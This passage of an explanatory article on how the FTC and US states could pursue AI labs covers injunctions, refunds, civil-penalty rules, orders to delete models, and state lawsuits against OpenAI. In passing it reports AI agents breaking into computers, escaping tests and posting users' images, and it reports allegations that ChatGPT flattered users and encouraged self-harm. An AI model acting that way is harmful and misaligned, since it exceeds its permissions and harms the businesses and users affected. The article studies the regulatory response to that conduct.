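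The FTC can also go directly to federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act and ask a judge to stop a practice, at first temporarily. But Section 13(b) applies only when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. In 2019 the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of an FTC case against the drug company Shire ViroPharma, whose conduct had ended five years before the agency sued.

Anthropic suspended some of its security tests after the break-ins, so it could argue that any violation is over. OpenAI would have more trouble making this argument because it has kept disclosing new cases. A court in California, where both labs are based, would not have to follow the Third Circuit.

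### How long do FTC investigations take?

The law sets no deadline for an investigation. The table shows how long the FTC took to settle or file a case in four well-known investigations.

| Company and subject | Investigation began | FTC's first public action | Time taken | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, misuse of users' data | March 2018, when the FTC confirmed it | Settlement, July 2019 | 16 months | $5 billion penalty |
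| Wyndham, hacked payment cards | April 2010 | Lawsuit, June 2012 | 26 months | Settlement, December 2015 |
| Amazon, Prime subscriptions | March 2021 | Lawsuit, June 2023 | 27 months | $2.5 billion settlement, September 2025 |
| LabMD, exposed patient files | January 2010 | Administrative complaint, August 2013 | 43 months | Court cancelled the order, June 2018 |

If this investigation began in June or July 2026 and took as long as those earlier cases, the FTC would act between late 2027 and early 2030. Those cases were large or bitterly contested, so a typical investigation probably takes less time. The labs' detailed logs and published accounts could also speed up this one. But President Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a different administration may decide whether to sue.

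### Can the FTC recover customers' money?

The FTC used to recover money for consumers through Section 13(b), until the Supreme Court ended the practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). The case concerned Scott Tucker, whose companies made short-term loans online. A customer who borrowed $300 could reasonably expect to repay $390, but the loan renewed automatically and could cost $975. A trial court ordered Tucker to pay $1.27 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the order because Section 13(b) lets the FTC seek only an injunction.

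The FTC can still seek refunds under Section 19, but usually only after it has won an administrative case and any appeals. It must then persuade a federal court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Advertising a safety feature that the lab knew didn't exist might meet that test, but carelessly leaving a test computer connected to the internet probably wouldn't. Section 19 also has a three-year time limit, which the FTC can meet by starting the administrative case before it expires.

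A company can agree to pay in a settlement even if a court could not easily have forced it to. DoNotPay, which sold the "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000.

### When does a violation carry a civil penalty?

ABC News noted that FTC investigations can result in civil penalties, according to Bot Mutiny. That is accurate in general but misleading about a first violation of Section 5. Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm that advises advertisers, explains that the FTC can't normally get penalties merely because an advertisement was unfair or deceptive. The agency needs something more:

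- **A broken order.** Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to be under an FTC order. Google and Meta are, because of earlier privacy cases, so a false statement about customers' data could cost either of them money at once.
- **A broken rule.** The FTC can seek penalties from a company that knowingly breaks one of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices. No such rule deals with agents that break into computers, and writing one would probably take years.
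- **Another statute.** The likeliest is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). It requires online services aimed at children, or that know a user is under 13, to get a parent's permission before collecting the child's personal data.
- **Prior notice.** The FTC can send a company a "notice of penalty offenses", which describes practices the agency has already condemned in contested cases. If the company knowingly does the same thing afterwards, it can owe penalties.

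In April 2023 the FTC sent almost 700 marketing companies a notice about product claims made without evidence, according to JD Supra. Sending a similar notice to every AI lab would cost little and would not require proof that any lab had broken the law. The notice would make unsupported safety claims riskier, but it wouldn't help with the break-ins, because the FTC has never found an agent's escape unlawful in a contested case.

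The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). It normally rises with inflation each January, but it did not in 2026. Another agency explained in a Federal Register (2026) notice that there was no cost-of-living adjustment for the year.

The earlier example of an invented lab that advertises an email agent that "stays within its permissions" can also show how the penalty works. In this version, the claim is false, the advertisement runs for 30 days and 5,000 people subscribe because of it.

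| Situation | What a court might count | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| First violation of Section 5, with no order, rule, other statute or notice | Nothing | $0 |
| The lab is under an order that forbids such claims | 30 days | $1,592,640 |
| The lab is under the same order | 5,000 subscribers | $265,440,000 |

How a court counts violations therefore matters far more than the exact amount per violation. But courts rarely impose anything near the maximum. They consider how blameworthy the company was, how much harm it did and what it can afford. In 1981 an appeals court agreed that Reader's Digest had committed a separate violation with each of the nearly 18 million imitation checks and similar items it mailed in violation of an FTC order. At the time, the limit was $10,000 per violation, so the maximum penalty was about $179 billion. The company had to pay $1.75 million, about ten cents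 per item.

Before filing a penalty case, the FTC must also notify the Justice Department, which has 45 days to decide whether to bring the case itself.

### Orders to delete data and models

The FTC could also make a lab delete models or algorithms that it built with improperly obtained data, which could hurt the lab more than most fines. The agency has already done this to several companies.

The FTC said that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, misled users about when it applied facial recognition to their photos and that it kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In a 2021 settlement, the company agreed to delete those photos and any models it had developed with users' photos.

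WW, formerly Weight Watchers, offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the company collected their data without proper parental permission. In 2022, WW agreed to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it, and to pay $1.5 million. The FTC could seek that penalty for a first violation because the case involved the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA).

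In 2023 Rite Aid agreed to delete the images of shoppers in its facial-recognition program, along with the models built with those images. It also agreed not to use facial recognition for security in its shops for five years.

Rite Aid could still sell medicine without facial recognition, but OpenAI can't run ChatGPT without its models. Removing a few customers' data from a large model is also difficult, because the model doesn't store its training data as separate files. Training adjusts billions of numbers in response to all the data together, and a single photograph may change many of them slightly. Researchers have developed "machine unlearning" methods to reduce the influence of particular data, but the surest way to remove that influence is to retrain the model without the data.

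Suppose a lab deceived 200,000 customers about the use of their photos, the photos made up 0.005 percent of a model's training data, and retraining the model would cost $300 million. Deleting the model would cost the lab $1,500 per customer, although the photos probably had little effect on how the model works. A judge might well find this excessive, since an FTC remedy must be reasonably related to the violation. A more realistic order would require the lab to delete the photos and leave them out of future models.

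The remedy also has to match the deception. If OpenAI truthfully told ChatGPT users that it would train models on their images, but failed to stop its agents from posting them online, the models didn't result from a deception. The FTC would have a better argument for deleting the models if OpenAI had trained them on images from people who had opted out, but no report alleges this. For most break-ins, the obvious order would be to delete whatever the agents took, such as the non-public data from the Australian portal. Even this deletion might have to wait, because OpenAI must keep evidence that the states and private plaintiffs need for their lawsuits.

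The current commission may be reluctant to order the deletion of a major model, because it cancelled even the milder Rytr order. But both parties' commissioners have supported the remedy before. The FTC voted unanimously for the Everalbum settlement, which it announced in January 2021, during Trump's first term.

### What the FTC's earlier AI inquiries produced

The FTC's 2023 investigation of OpenAI is the closest comparison to this one. The FTC demanded information about possible "deceptive practices relating to risks of harm to consumers", as quoted in Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023). It asked how the company trained its models, assessed their risks and described them to the public. More than three years later, no complaint, settlement or closing letter is publicly known. The FTC may have closed the investigation quietly, left it open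 or merged it with the new one.

The FTC began studying AI partnerships in January 2024. Its staff published a report in January 2025 on how big technology companies' investments in AI developers could affect competition and access to the resources developers need, according to Bitdefender's *FTC Demands Answers from AI 'Companion' Makers on Kids' Safety*. The report described, for example, agreements that required developers to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. It did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

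The FTC's study of companion chatbots appears unfinished. The agency announced that its commissioners voted 3–0 in September 2025 to send orders to seven companies, including OpenAI but not Anthropic. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave the companies 45 days to answer. On 23 June 2026 MLex (2026) still called the report "forthcoming", and the agency does not appear to have published it since. MLex also reported that Ferguson signalled a cautious approach to enforcement on chatbots at first.

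These inquiries have not led to a public charge against a lab, but the two studies were not meant to produce one. The 2023 investigation is a stronger reason to doubt that the current one will produce a quick result, although the FTC had no break-ins to investigate then.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. PPC Land (2026) reports that the complaint has ten counts. The state alleges deceptive trade practices, negligence and fraud, among other things, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, damages and the surrender of profits.

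Florida also claims strict liability, under which the seller of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care. OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. According to Almazora, Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that courts have not settled whether AI systems are products or services, and that the answer could affect how much it owes for harm.

On 14 October, the day the FTC sent its first demands, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Each state filed in its own courts, but the suits share lawyers and large parts of their text, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, so the suits are hard to dismiss as the work of Trump's opponents.

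The states mainly claim that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds, especially to parents. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide, violence and delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. They also accuse OpenAI of designing the chatbot to flatter users and make them dependent on it, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. They cite the company's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research as evidence that its image of safety was false.

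The suits overlap with the FTC's investigation where they cover rogue agents. The states cite OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face, and Iowa makes a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents. The safety claims about ChatGPT look stronger, because the states can name consumers who relied on the chatbot and came to harm, while the known break-ins mostly injured businesses.

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and the states' allegations may all concern events before then, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press story. Better protection now would help OpenAI argue against an injunction,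 but it wouldn't rebut a claim that the company misled people earlier. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, found that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

OpenAI also said that in its review of misbehaving models it had found nothing close to the July attack. The other incidents may have been much less severe, but there were many.

Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation, plus another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). Suppose all 5,000 subscribers to the invented email agent lived in Arkansas, the false claim hurt 400 of them who were older or disabled, and a court counted one violation per subscriber. The maximum penalty would be $50 million plus $4 million, or $54 million. The FTC could not get a civil penalty for the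 same first violation. Some of the other states are seeking more, up to $50,000 per violation, according to *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (Radar Digital, 2026).

OpenAI may worry more about the orders the states want. Stan reports that Arkansas has asked a county court to halt tests of the company's most advanced models until independent monitors have verified the safeguards. The state also wants the court to forbid self-improving models unless OpenAI shows that they will act in line with human values. In September, Florida asked for a halt to ChatGPT's development while its case continues. A judge may hesitate to set development policy for a company that operates worldwide, and there is no agreed test for whether a model will act in line with human values. The states may find the requests more useful as bargaining positions.

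In August 2026, such bargaining produced an $18 billion settlement between Meta and nearly every state over harm to young users of its social networks. Only nine states have sued OpenAI, but a coalition of 42 attorneys general opened an investigation of the company in June, according to The Next Web (2026). New York subpoenaed documents on advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and internal policies. If many of those states also sued, OpenAI would have a strong reason to seek one settlement with all of them, and it might agree to limits on its agents that the FTC would struggle to win in court.
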